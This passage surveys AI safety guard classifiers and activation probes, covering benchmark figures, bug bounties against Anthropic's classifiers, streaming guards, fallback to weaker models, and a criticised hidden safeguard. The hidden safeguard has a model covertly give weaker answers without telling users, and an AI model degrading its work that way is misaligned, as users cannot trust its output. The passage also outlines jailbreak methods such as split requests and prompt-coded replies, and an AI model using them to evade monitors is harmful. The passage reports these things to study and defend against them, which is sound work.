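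Rounding probably affects reasoning guards more, because they write many tokens before the verdict. The best evidence comes from activation probes, a related type of classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, ran the same texts with different batch sizes and number formats. This changed 0.076% of verdicts when the probe read the activations at the end of the prompt, and 12.9% when it read them after the model had begun to write different words in the two runs. In bf16, changing only the batch size made a quarter of the runs diverge by the twentieth token. These probes classified film reviews and text-message spam, so the rates for safety guards may differ.

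Batching could affect trained refusal in the same way. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) tested for this effect using prompts near a model's boundary between refusing and answering. Further checks narrowed an initial positive result to a limited finding about one model.

Several projects now offer ways to prevent rounding differences. Thinking Machines released routines that keep the order of addition fixed, which made all 1,000 replies in its test identical. In a test with a smaller model, the routines increased the time for a batch of 1,000 short replies from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, built on this work. vLLM, another such program, has a similar mode, which is still in beta according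 to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*. *CoRun* (2026) avoids most of the special routines by padding batches to the same shape, since most standard routines give a token the same result at any position in a batch of that shape.

The fixes do not yet work for every model. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared logits bit by bit under four configurations of the vLLM and SGLang modes. With Llama 3.1 8B, the logits matched in every test under three of the four configurations. With Gemma 3 4B, which is not on vLLM's list of validated models, all four had mismatches. The team's own program, Vosti, comes with a machine-checked proof, and its logits matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It generated text 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than the ordinary modes.

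Rounding has little practical effect on most guards. If it moves scores by at most 0.01, and 0.5% of prompts score within 0.01 of the threshold, at most 0.5% of decisions can change. A provider who needs an exact record of why the system blocked a request has more reason to use reproducible software.

### Taxonomies and constitutions

The threshold sets how high a score must be for the guard to flag a prompt, and the training data determines which prompts score that high. Many open guards start from a taxonomy, a list of harm categories such as Llama Guard's 14. People or models sort example prompts into the categories, and the guard learns from these labels. A category such as "cyber abuse" names a topic without specifying which requests on that topic are acceptable. OpenAI points out that a classifier trained this way is never given the policy the labelers followed and has to infer it from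 their labels.

HaloGuard 1.0 follows the approach of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and starts from a constitution, a document that describes the harmful requests to block and the legitimate ones to allow. The document has 46 parts, 29 on types of harm and 17 on ordinary harmless use, with 2,940 subcategories in all. Language models generated most of the roughly 1.23 million training prompts from it.

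For each harmful subcategory, the developers also created a harmless counterpart on the same topic, with much of the same vocabulary. Words such as "accelerant" and "pour pattern" appear both in requests for help with arson and in questions about fire investigation. When harmful and harmless prompts both contain these words, the guard can't rely on them to tell the two apart and has to learn other signs of the user's purpose. For the same reason, the developers disguised both kinds of prompt with role-play and unusual formatting.

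The finished guard classifies a prompt without having the constitution as input. People can read and debate the constitution, but the network only approximates it, so the guard is not an inspectable rule in the sense defined earlier. To change a policy, the developers have to generate new examples and train the guard again. With gpt-oss-safeguard, by contrast, a provider can edit the policy and use it right away.

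That flexibility doesn't ensure that the model applies the policy correctly. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tested the models with several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the label for every policy was right. The larger model got 46.3% of cases right, the smaller one 43.6%, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 Thinking 43.2%. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can do better than a model that reasons from the policy.

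A detailed constitution can't make up for gaps in the training data. An early version of HaloGuard, whose translated training prompts were all harmful, learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The released version was trained on translations of both harmful and harmless prompts, but the problem remains in some languages. The smaller model flags 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages, compared with 22.1% in English on the same evaluation. In practice, the same threshold is far stricter for people writing in these languages than for people writing in English. The developers attribute the remaining problem to a shortage of training examples.

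### Benchmark results and who produced them

Guard comparisons usually report F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). An F1 of 83% could mean that both are 83%, or that precision is 100% and recall is 71%. The first guard blocks some harmless prompts, while the second blocks no harmless prompts but misses 29% of harmful ones. Precision also depends on how common harmful prompts are in the test set, so figures from different sets aren't directly comparable.

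Astroware AI tested its own guards on seven public sets of prompts. The HaloGuard 1.0 model with 0.8 billion parameters had an average precision of 91.8% and a recall of 90.5%. The 4-billion-parameter model had 92.3% and 92.2%. For the other guards, *HaloGuard 1.0* compares only F1:

| Guard | Parameters | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard 1.0 | 4 billion | 92.1% |
| HaloGuard 1.0 | 0.8 billion | 90.9% |
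| PolyGuard-Qwen | 7 billion | 87.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8 billion | 86.2% |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 85.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 75.9% |

These results don't show that the constitution caused the difference, because HaloGuard 1.0 also has a different base model and different training data from its competitors. The paper gives inconsistent error rates for the larger model. In one place, the model flags 4.7% of harmless prompts and misses 7.7% of harmful ones, and in another the figures are 3.5% and 9.6%.

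Some of the apparent errors come from the test labels. Astroware AI reviewed 1,420 cases in which its guards disagreed with the benchmark and judged the benchmark wrong in 51.5% of them. One prompt labeled as harmful asked for 20 ways to say "I hate you", and another asked for a joke about men. After correcting such labels, the company reports that the smaller model missed 3.1% of harmful prompts instead of 9.5%. The correction favors the guard, because the company judged the labels by its own constitution and reviewed only disagreements, which left out any cases where the guard and the benchmark made the same mistake.

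Mozilla.ai publishes its own measurements of the three guards below, none of which it developed. The last two columns give the share of harmless prompts each guard flagged on XSTest and OR-Bench, two public sets that test for excessive blocking.

| Guard | F1, OpenAI's moderation set | False positives, XSTest | False positives, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmAug-Guard | 81.5% | 3.6% | 28.8% |
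| Llama Guard 3 | 84.1% | 2.8% | 12.6% |
| WildGuard | 81.6% | 1.2% | 78.9% |

The F1 scores are within three points of each other, but on OR-Bench WildGuard flags six times as many harmless prompts as Llama Guard 3. WildGuard flags the fewest harmless prompts on XSTest, so a buyer who looked only at that test would choose the guard that does worst on OR-Bench. XSTest has only 250 harmless prompts, of which WildGuard flags three and the other two guards flag nine and seven.

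Different testers can also get different results for the same guard. On OpenAI's moderation set, Mozilla.ai measured an F1 of 81.6% for WildGuard, while Astroware AI measured 72.1%. The testers may have used different samples, settings or definitions of harm. OpenAI measured 82.9% on that set for both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard, but used its internal policies as the instructions. A gap of a few points between guards in separate reports is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

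Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* avoids some of these problems by running many guards on the same 7,232 prompts at temperature 0. It reports recall separately from specificity, the share of harmless prompts that a guard lets through. The firm made the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, whose Nemotron guards are among the models tested, though it describes its analysis as independent. Artificial Analysis wrote the policy for guards that need one, including gpt-oss-safeguard, so those guards' scores partly reflect how well that policy matches the labels in each test set.

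## Classifiers that watch a conversation as it is generated

A chat service that shows each word as the model writes it needs a classifier that can judge a reply before it is finished, so a guard that scores only finished text is of limited use. Anthropic has published detailed accounts of two such classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original system, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that needs much less compute. Both systems aim to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

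### The 2025 system

Sharma and colleagues started from a constitution, as HaloGuard 1.0 later did. For chemical weapons, its harmless categories included explaining the properties of household chemicals, and its harmful ones included purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training wrote requests in every category, then wrote harmful and harmless replies to them. To add variety, the team had software translate and paraphrase these examples or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also added harmless requests written by contractors.

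The team trained an input classifier and an output classifier on this data. The input classifier read the prompt before the model replied. It also learned to block prompts meant to set up a code between user and model, because a coded reply could get past the output classifier. The output classifier read only the reply. After every token, it estimated the probability that the complete reply would be harmful, and the system stopped the reply as soon as the estimate passed a threshold.

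A single high estimate stops the reply permanently. To reflect this, training gradually shifted the loss (the error it tries to reduce) from using each token's own estimate to using the highest estimate so far. This penalized an early false alarm through the rest of the text.

Anthropic tested a prototype through a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to report flaws. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that works across most harmful requests in a domain. They submitted 113 reports, but none described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives. However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so it was unusable as a product.

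For the next version, the team used smaller classifiers, many more harmless examples and new thresholds. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that in a test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against trained refusal alone and 4.4% succeeded when the classifiers were added. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. This version covered only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues note that the same method had a false positive rate of about 1.74% with a constitution for all four kinds of weapon.

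Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on it. The system withstood the attacks for five days. By the end, four participants had answers to all eight questions, and one of them had used a universal jailbreak. Participants could see immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but a provider could retrain them once it noticed an attack.

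### Reading the reply together with the prompt

Further testing revealed a weakness in checking the two sides of a conversation separately. Some attackers split a harmful request into pieces that looked harmless and had the model put them together. Others had the model disguise its reply so that only someone who had seen the prompt could understand it.

In the notation used earlier, an output classifier computes g(Y), so it must give the same reply the same score whatever the prompt was. If the prompt assigns innocent names to dangerous substances, the reply contains only those names and g(Y) is low. An exchange classifier computes g(p, Y), so it can give the same reply a high score after this prompt and a low score after an ordinary one.

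An attacker who uses these disguises to get past the classifiers may get a worse answer. When Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of very hard science questions, its accuracy was 74.2% on the plain questions, 49% with one disguise and 32.3% with another. The gap between the two disguises suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

The new exchange classifier first reads the prompt alone. While the model writes, the classifier reads the reply in small batches of tokens, each time with all the earlier text. Software stores the computations for the earlier text so the classifier does not repeat them. The team used their existing input classifier, which needed no special training for this. It was larger than the output classifier it replaced, so the new system needed 50% more computing than the old pair of classifiers.

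### A cheap check on everything and a costly check on some

To reduce the compute required, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade in which a lightweight classifier reads all traffic and passes suspicious cases to a more compute-intensive one. The first classifier can have a low threshold without causing many refusals, because its flags only prompt the second classifier to check the case.

In the first cascade, the first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second-stage classifier and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit per exchange, the cascade uses an average of 1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, so a smaller second stage would save little. The whole system needed 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, though a newer, more efficient second-stage model alone accounted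 for a factor of 3.

The second classifier in a cascade checks only the exchanges that the first one passes on, so it cannot catch harmful exchanges that the first one misses. If the first passes on 95% of harmful exchanges and the second flags 95% of those, the cascade catches about 90%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first classifier's threshold low enough to pass on the vast majority of the attacks they had collected.

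### The activation probe

A much cheaper first stage can reuse work that the guarded model has already done. As the model processes each token, it computes activations and normally discards them. An activation probe turns them into a harm score. For token t, the probe in the January 2026 system computes a logit and then a probability:

z_t = Wᵀψ_t + b

p_t = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t))

Here ψ_t lists the model's activations at that token from all of its layers. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight from the list W, sums the results and adds a constant b. The second line turns the logit into a number between 0 and 1. For Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, such a probe would take about 377,000 operations per token. Running even the smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion.

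A single word can produce a high logit in a harmless text, so during training the probe averages the logits of the last 16 tokens. Suppose one token has a logit of 10 and the 15 before it have −3. On its own, that token would get a probability of over 99.9%, but the average logit is −2.2, which corresponds to 10%. In use, the probe instead takes an exponential moving average, which gives recent tokens more weight and means the server only has to store one number per conversation.

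The training labels create another difficulty because each label describes a whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. If two conversations begin with the same harmless opening and only one turns harmful, an ordinary loss rewards high scores on the opening in one conversation and low scores in the other. The best compromise is to score the opening at 50%, although nothing harmful has happened yet.

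Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting the tokens. If z̄_t is the averaged logit at token t, the weight of that token in the loss is

w_t = e^(z̄_t/τ) / Σ e^(z̄_s/τ),

where the sum runs over all tokens s in the exchange. The constant τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores. Take an exchange with four positions whose averaged logits are −4, −4, −3 and 2. The last position gets 98.8% of the weight. The table shows the resulting loss for each possible label, where a higher loss means a stronger push to change the scores.

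| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.80 | 0.17 |
| Harmless | 0.55 | 2.10 |

If the exchange turns out to be harmful, equal weights penalize the probe for its correct low scores on the opening, while softmax weights barely do. If the exchange is harmless, the high score at the end is a false alarm, and softmax weights penalize it about four times as heavily as equal weights do. This weighting matches how the probe is used, since one high score is enough to stop a reply.

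The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to break the system. With thresholds set to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the probe missed 1.4% of the attacks. It did better than the classifier that used less compute in the first cascade, and almost as well as the one that used more. Removing the averaging, the weighting or some of the layers made the results worse. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, which is a reason not to let it block anything alone. Anthropic had earlier found that simple linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the guarded model.

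A probe and a separate classifier also make different mistakes. Their scores on the attacks were less closely correlated than those of two separate classifiers, and averaging the two caught more attacks than either did alone. The final system therefore keeps the probe's score when it passes an exchange to the second stage. It combines the two logits as

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

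If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final logit is −0.25, so the classifier largely cancels the probe's mildly positive score. If the probe gives 6 and the classifier still gives −3, the final logit is 1.95.

### Four systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems, including their new implementation of the 2025 design. They counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", which they defined as attacks that got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

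| System | Computing (2025 design = 100%) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Refusal rate on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
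| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The large saving in compute is the least disputable result in the table. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final system would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

The last refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment, in which a system scores real traffic without acting on it. The final system ran this way on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe passed 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of the queries it received.

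Anthropic describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries and as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. It is strictly a flag rate, because Cunningham and colleagues counted all flagged queries, including any harmful ones. The comparison with 0.38% also exaggerates the progress. That figure came from 5,000 conversations and a different constitution, and the team's own implementation of the same 2025 design refused only 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The final system also refused more than the exchange classifier (0.038%) and the cascade without a probe (0.036%). The difference is small, about one more refusal per 8,000 queries, and the systems guarded different models at different times. But the table does not support the idea that adding the probe reduced refusals.

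The counts of vulnerabilities are too small to rank the systems. If the final system had the same rate as the 2025 design, we would expect 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and one or none would turn up about 12% of the time. Allowing for the uncertainty in the older rate, which is based on only 13 cases, raises that figure to about 15%. The evidence that the final system improves on the two-stage cascade is weaker still, since at the cascade's rate one or none would turn up 48% of the time. The evidence that the cascade improves on the 2025 design is somewhat stronger, because at the 2025 design's rate, five or fewer vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries would turn up only about 5% of the time.

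These probabilities assume that every query has the same small chance of success. In practice, one skilled attacker can find several vulnerabilities while hundreds of others find none. The organizers also changed the contest for the last two systems by replacing four of the eight questions, giving participants the old questions with their grading guides, and raising the top reward to $35,000. Some of these changes probably made attacks easier to find, so the newer systems may be better than their rates indicate.

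No participant in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the cascade or the final system. According to a footnote, however, experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty without a winner therefore shows only that an attack was hard for its participants to find for the reward offered. The same caution applies to the result for the final system.

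### When a flag comes partway through a reply

If a service sends each token as soon as the model produces it, a flag stops only the tokens not yet sent. The application can remove the text already shown, but the user may have read or copied it. If a model writes 50 tokens per second and the classifier's score arrives 0.2 seconds late, the user gets about ten tokens after the one that triggered the flag.

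Faulty software can make this much worse. During the 2025 bounty, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a bug that let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had correctly flagged a reply.

Averaging scores also delays detection. If the logits jump from −3 to 3 when the harmful part begins, a 16-token average rises above zero only at the ninth harmful token. Nine tokens can be less than a single sentence, so stopping there would cut off nearly all of a long set of instructions.

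One remedy is to hold each token until its score arrives. Alfano, Stein and colleagues did this in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), with a probe for Beam, a large model from Reflection AI. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe running on one of the model's chips, the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds and total output fell by 4.8%. Giving the probe its own chip reduced the loss of output to 0.6%.

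Holding tokens this way prevents leaks caused by late scores, but it cannot recall earlier text that scored as harmless at the time. Alfano and colleagues divided recorded agent sessions into chunks, each a distinct request, action or explanation, and had a language model label each one. They then checked when the probe first raised an alert in the 2,828 sessions with harmful content:

| First alert | Sessions | Share |
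|---|---|---|
| Before the first harmful chunk | 279 | 10% |
| Within the first harmful chunk | 1,586 | 56% |
| After the first harmful chunk | 795 | 28% |
| Never | 168 | 6% |

In more than a quarter of the sessions, the alert came after the first harmful chunk had ended. For an agent, that chunk may be a command that has already run, and stopping the text does not undo it.

A service can also release text in larger pieces. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a guard that checks each completed sentence in a buffer while the model writes the next one, and releases only sentences that pass. This lets the guard judge a complete thought and limits the delay to about one sentence.

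A provider must also decide what happens if the probe is slow or crashes. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source library that runs probes in two ways. An inline probe can abort a request before the next token, but the model has to wait for it. An asynchronous probe runs alongside the model without delaying it, so its alert may come after the text has gone out. For inline probes, the developer can set a time limit and choose whether the request continues without a score ("fail open") or stops ("fail closed"). When a server is overloaded, failing open reduces protection, while failing closed refuses harmless requests for reasons unrelated to their content.

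### Judging an unfinished reply

*FreoStream* (2026) defines a streaming guard as a function that takes the user's request, the reply so far and the newest token, returns "safe" or "unsafe", and either lets the reply continue or blocks it. The main limitation, even for a probe without any delay, is that it has to judge the reply before the model has finished writing it.

One response is to forecast harm. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a guard called StreamGuard to estimate how harmful the likely continuations of an unfinished reply are. In the paper's tests, StreamGuard stopped more replies on time and missed fewer harmful ones than a comparable guard trained to find the point where harm begins. However, the same beginning can lead to both harmful and harmless endings. If 60% of the replies a model might sample from some point are harmful, a guard that stops there also blocks the 40%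 that are harmless.

Guards can stop too early even without this aim. For *NExT-Guard* (2026), human annotators marked the first unsafe token in 300 replies. Two existing guards trained on labels for individual tokens tended to stop replies well before that point, apparently in reaction to keywords. According to *SentGuard*, judging single tokens makes decisions unstable and causes frequent false positives, especially when a model reasons at length and the evidence builds up slowly.

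The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of tokens checked in a reply, as it does with the number of windows in a long document. Alfano and colleagues therefore set their thresholds to limit the share of harmless sessions with at least one alert. When they limited that share to 5% on deliberately difficult sessions, their probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 real, harmless coding sessions, some of which were as long as a million tokens.

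They also compared two ways of labeling the training data, the issue that the softmax-weighted loss was meant to address. One set of probes learned from a label for each chunk and the other from a single label for each session. A standard measure of detection at low false positive rates, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, gave these results for the best-matched pair at one training setting:

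| Training labels | Finding harmful requests | Finding harmful replies and actions | Finding harmful sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per chunk | 0.900 | 0.863 | 0.947 |
| One per session | 0.641 | 0.614 | 0.958 |

Both sets used a form of softmax weighting. A probe with session labels was slightly better at recognizing that a session contained harm, but much worse at locating it. Session labels could be enough for a provider that only wants to review or ban accounts, but a provider that wants to stop the harmful step and let the rest of the work continue needs the finer labels.

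### Probes at other companies

Google uses probes to detect cyber misuse in its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) examines probes that read only the prompt, so they don't have to judge unfinished replies. Prompt length makes this difficult, because Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens.

A probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt misses a short harmful passage in a long text. If 200 harmful tokens have a logit of 5 and 899,800 others have −3, the average is −2.998. Using the highest score instead finds the passage, but it also reacts to a chance high score on any harmless token. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues average the scores over windows of ten tokens, giving more relevant tokens more weight, and use the highest average.

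| Classifier | Long attack prompts missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks over several turns missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over the prompt | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% |
| Selected probe, highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% |

The selected probe was trained only on short prompts. Training a different probe on long ones gave similar overall accuracy but cost 22 times as much. The probe and the language model have different strengths here, which again favors a cascade. Google's version uses two thresholds. The probe passes prompts that score below the lower one, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Flash judged about 8% of prompts, and the cascade cost about a fiftieth as much as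 Flash alone. It also made slightly fewer errors, though the margins of error overlap. Google's probe can flag a prompt without review by a second model, whereas Anthropic's cannot.

Average results on a test set are a poor guide to performance against attackers who adapt. The selected probe missed 42.5% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, and Flash missed 20.7%. Kramár and colleagues state that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

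The probe from Reflection AI carries information from earlier tokens forward in a small memory, so a request can raise the score of the actions that follow it. At the setting that allowed alerts in 5% of harmless validation sessions, it flagged 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model given written instructions. When Alfano and colleagues asked only whether a session contained any harm, the gap narrowed to 94.1% against 92.6%. On single requests outside a longer session, Kimi K3 and two other language models did better than the probe at low false positive rates. Allowing alerts in only 1% of harmless validation sessions cut the probe's recall on chunks to 65.0%.

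Activation probes seem to have some inherent weaknesses. *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes*, a post about a 2025 study, reports that single words could set off a probe for high-stakes conversations, as in a remark about a food delivery that came through an emergency exit. Serious content scored lower when it was inside a joke. The study also found that a probe combined with a language model worked better than either alone, a result Anthropic and Google later found too.

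*How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how OpenAI uses the same arrangement for a different purpose, to monitor its own agents for unauthorized behavior. Activation probes run first, then a model reviews suspicious cases, agents investigate them, and people respond.

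## What the system does after a request is flagged

A classifier's flag is only a signal, and the provider has to decide what the system does with it. The main options are:

| Response | What the system does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Sends no answer | A harmless user gets nothing |
| Stop | Cuts off the reply partway | The user may already have read the harmful part |
| Fall back | Has a less capable model answer | An attacker still gets the weaker model's help |
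| Pause | Waits for the user to confirm | Offers no protection if the user is the attacker |
| Restrict the account | Applies stricter rules to later requests | Also affects the user's harmless work |
| Log | Stores the exchange for later review | Does not prevent the harm |

One classifier can trigger several of these responses, each at its own threshold. A provider could log every exchange that scores above 0.3, send those above 0.6 to a weaker model, and suspend an account only after repeated scores above 0.95.

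### Handing the request to a weaker model

Anthropic chose fallback as the main response to flagged requests for Claude Fable 5, which it launched on June 9, 2026. When a classifier flagged a request in the company's apps, Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model, answered instead, and a notice told the user about the switch. In its launch post, Anthropic said fallback happened in less than 5% of sessions. That figure counts a session even if only one of its requests was flagged, so it isn't comparable with a flag rate per request. If each request had an independent 0.25% chance of being flagged, about 5% of sessions with 20 requests would contain at least one flag.

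The launch post names three areas. The cybersecurity classifiers cover writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and other steps of an attack, such as scouting a network and moving from one computer to the next. In a test without attempts at evasion, they kept Fable 5 from making any progress on such tasks. Another set of classifiers looks for distillation, the large-scale collection of a model's answers to train a competing model.

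The biology and chemistry classifiers were the broadest. Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions about weapons, but Fable 5 passed most requests in these fields to Opus 4.8 because Anthropic was no longer sure the narrow block was enough. Without special training, models of this class had beaten specialized protein models at predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The virus in the test is used in gene therapy, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. In August, Anthropic narrowed these classifiers and cut biology blocks by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

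Fallback changes which threshold makes sense. The table below gives invented amounts of damage for each response.

| Response | Damage if the request is harmful | Damage if it is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with the strong model | 9 | 0 |
| Fall back to the weaker model | 1 | 0.2 |
| Refuse | 0 | 1 |

Without fallback, the provider should refuse any request with more than a 10% chance of being harmful, as in the earlier threshold example. With fallback, it should answer fully below 2.4%, use the weaker model between 2.4% and 44%, and refuse above that. The provider can therefore flag many more doubtful requests, because each false positive harms the user less. But fallback would offer little protection if the weaker model could do nearly as much damage as the strong one.

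Opus models have their own classifiers, so they can also block a request that Fable has passed down. Users of Anthropic's apps can turn off automatic switching. A flag then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or manually send it to a weaker model. With switching on, the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back, and the classifiers may then flag the earlier message again.

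The API, the interface through which developers' programs call the model, handles flagged requests differently. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it blocks the request and returns the reason, and it tries another model only if the developer has set up a fallback. The developer can write code to retry the request or have Anthropic's servers retry it. If the servers do it, Anthropic picks a suitable model for each category, or the developer names up to three models to try in order. If a fallback model is overloaded, the developer gets the refusal.

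When a classifier stops a streamed reply partway, a weaker fallback model continues from the text already sent. If the developer asked for the complete reply at once, the fallback model starts over without the partial text. After a switch, the servers store the choice for about an hour and send later turns straight to the fallback model. This avoids an attempt by Fable that a classifier would probably block again.

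Anthropic also required 30-day storage of all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar capability, including traffic through other companies' cloud services. The company can use the stored traffic to detect attacks spread over many requests that each look harmless, and to find false positives. Anthropic said it would not train models on this data, would log every time a person accessed it, and would delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

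### One model, several products

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights and differ in their safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to the partners in Project Glasswing, a program for organizations that defend critical software, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. It also planned to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards for a small number of biology researchers while keeping the cybersecurity safeguards in place.

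The two products score about the same on tests that don't trigger the classifiers. On cybersecurity tests, Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 is in effect generating the answers. A benchmark score for Fable 5 in these areas therefore measures the whole system and provides little evidence of what Fable 5's weights can do.

The pattern continued after a suspension in June, with Fable 5 returning on July 1, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to everyone and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, outside security teams can now apply for advanced capabilities on Mythos 5.2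 and several other models through the Cyber Verification Program, and outside researchers can apply to a Life Sciences Verification Program.

With verification, the provider relies less on the content of a request and more on who sent it. This helps with dual-use work, which has both legitimate and harmful uses. A request to prove that a software flaw is exploitable may read the same whether it comes from the software's maintainer or from a thief, so no classifier given only the text can distinguish the two.

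The arrangement also leaves the model's full capability in one set of files. Someone who stole the weights would not have to get past the classifiers, which run separately. The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 acknowledges that a well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of obtaining the model's unrestricted biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights.

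### The safeguard that users could not see

At launch, Fable 5 also had a safeguard against helping with "frontier LLM development", which meant work on the most advanced language models, such as building training infrastructure or designing specialized chips. Unlike the other safeguards, this one did not notify users. According to the original system card, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Fable 5 would "not fall back to a different model" and would keep answering, but less effectively.

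According to *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, the card listed three kinds of methods for changing the model's behavior. Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives. Steering vectors are lists of numbers added to the model's activations. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra or selected weights. With any of them, the user gets a reply from the model they chose, and it may look like an honest attempt. An engineer whose training program ran slowly could not tell whether the task was hard, the model had made a mistake or the safeguard had weakened the answer.

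Anthropic limited this work because Fable 5 might speed up other developers whose systems posed similar risks without comparable safeguards. The company's terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, but the developers most willing to break the terms would ignore a ban. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that a spokesperson later added a national security reason. The United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and Anthropic did not want Claude to help adversaries catch up.

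Anthropic hid the safeguard for a different reason, which it explained in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. The company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said a hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives.

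The passage was one paragraph in a 319-page document, but critics found it within hours. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic had estimated the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. People who worked on AI took little reassurance from this, because none of them could check which answers were affected. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI safety was a cover for monopoly. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhanded way.

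Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, also objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while denying others that help. He argued that the frontier would therefore still advance and power would become more concentrated.

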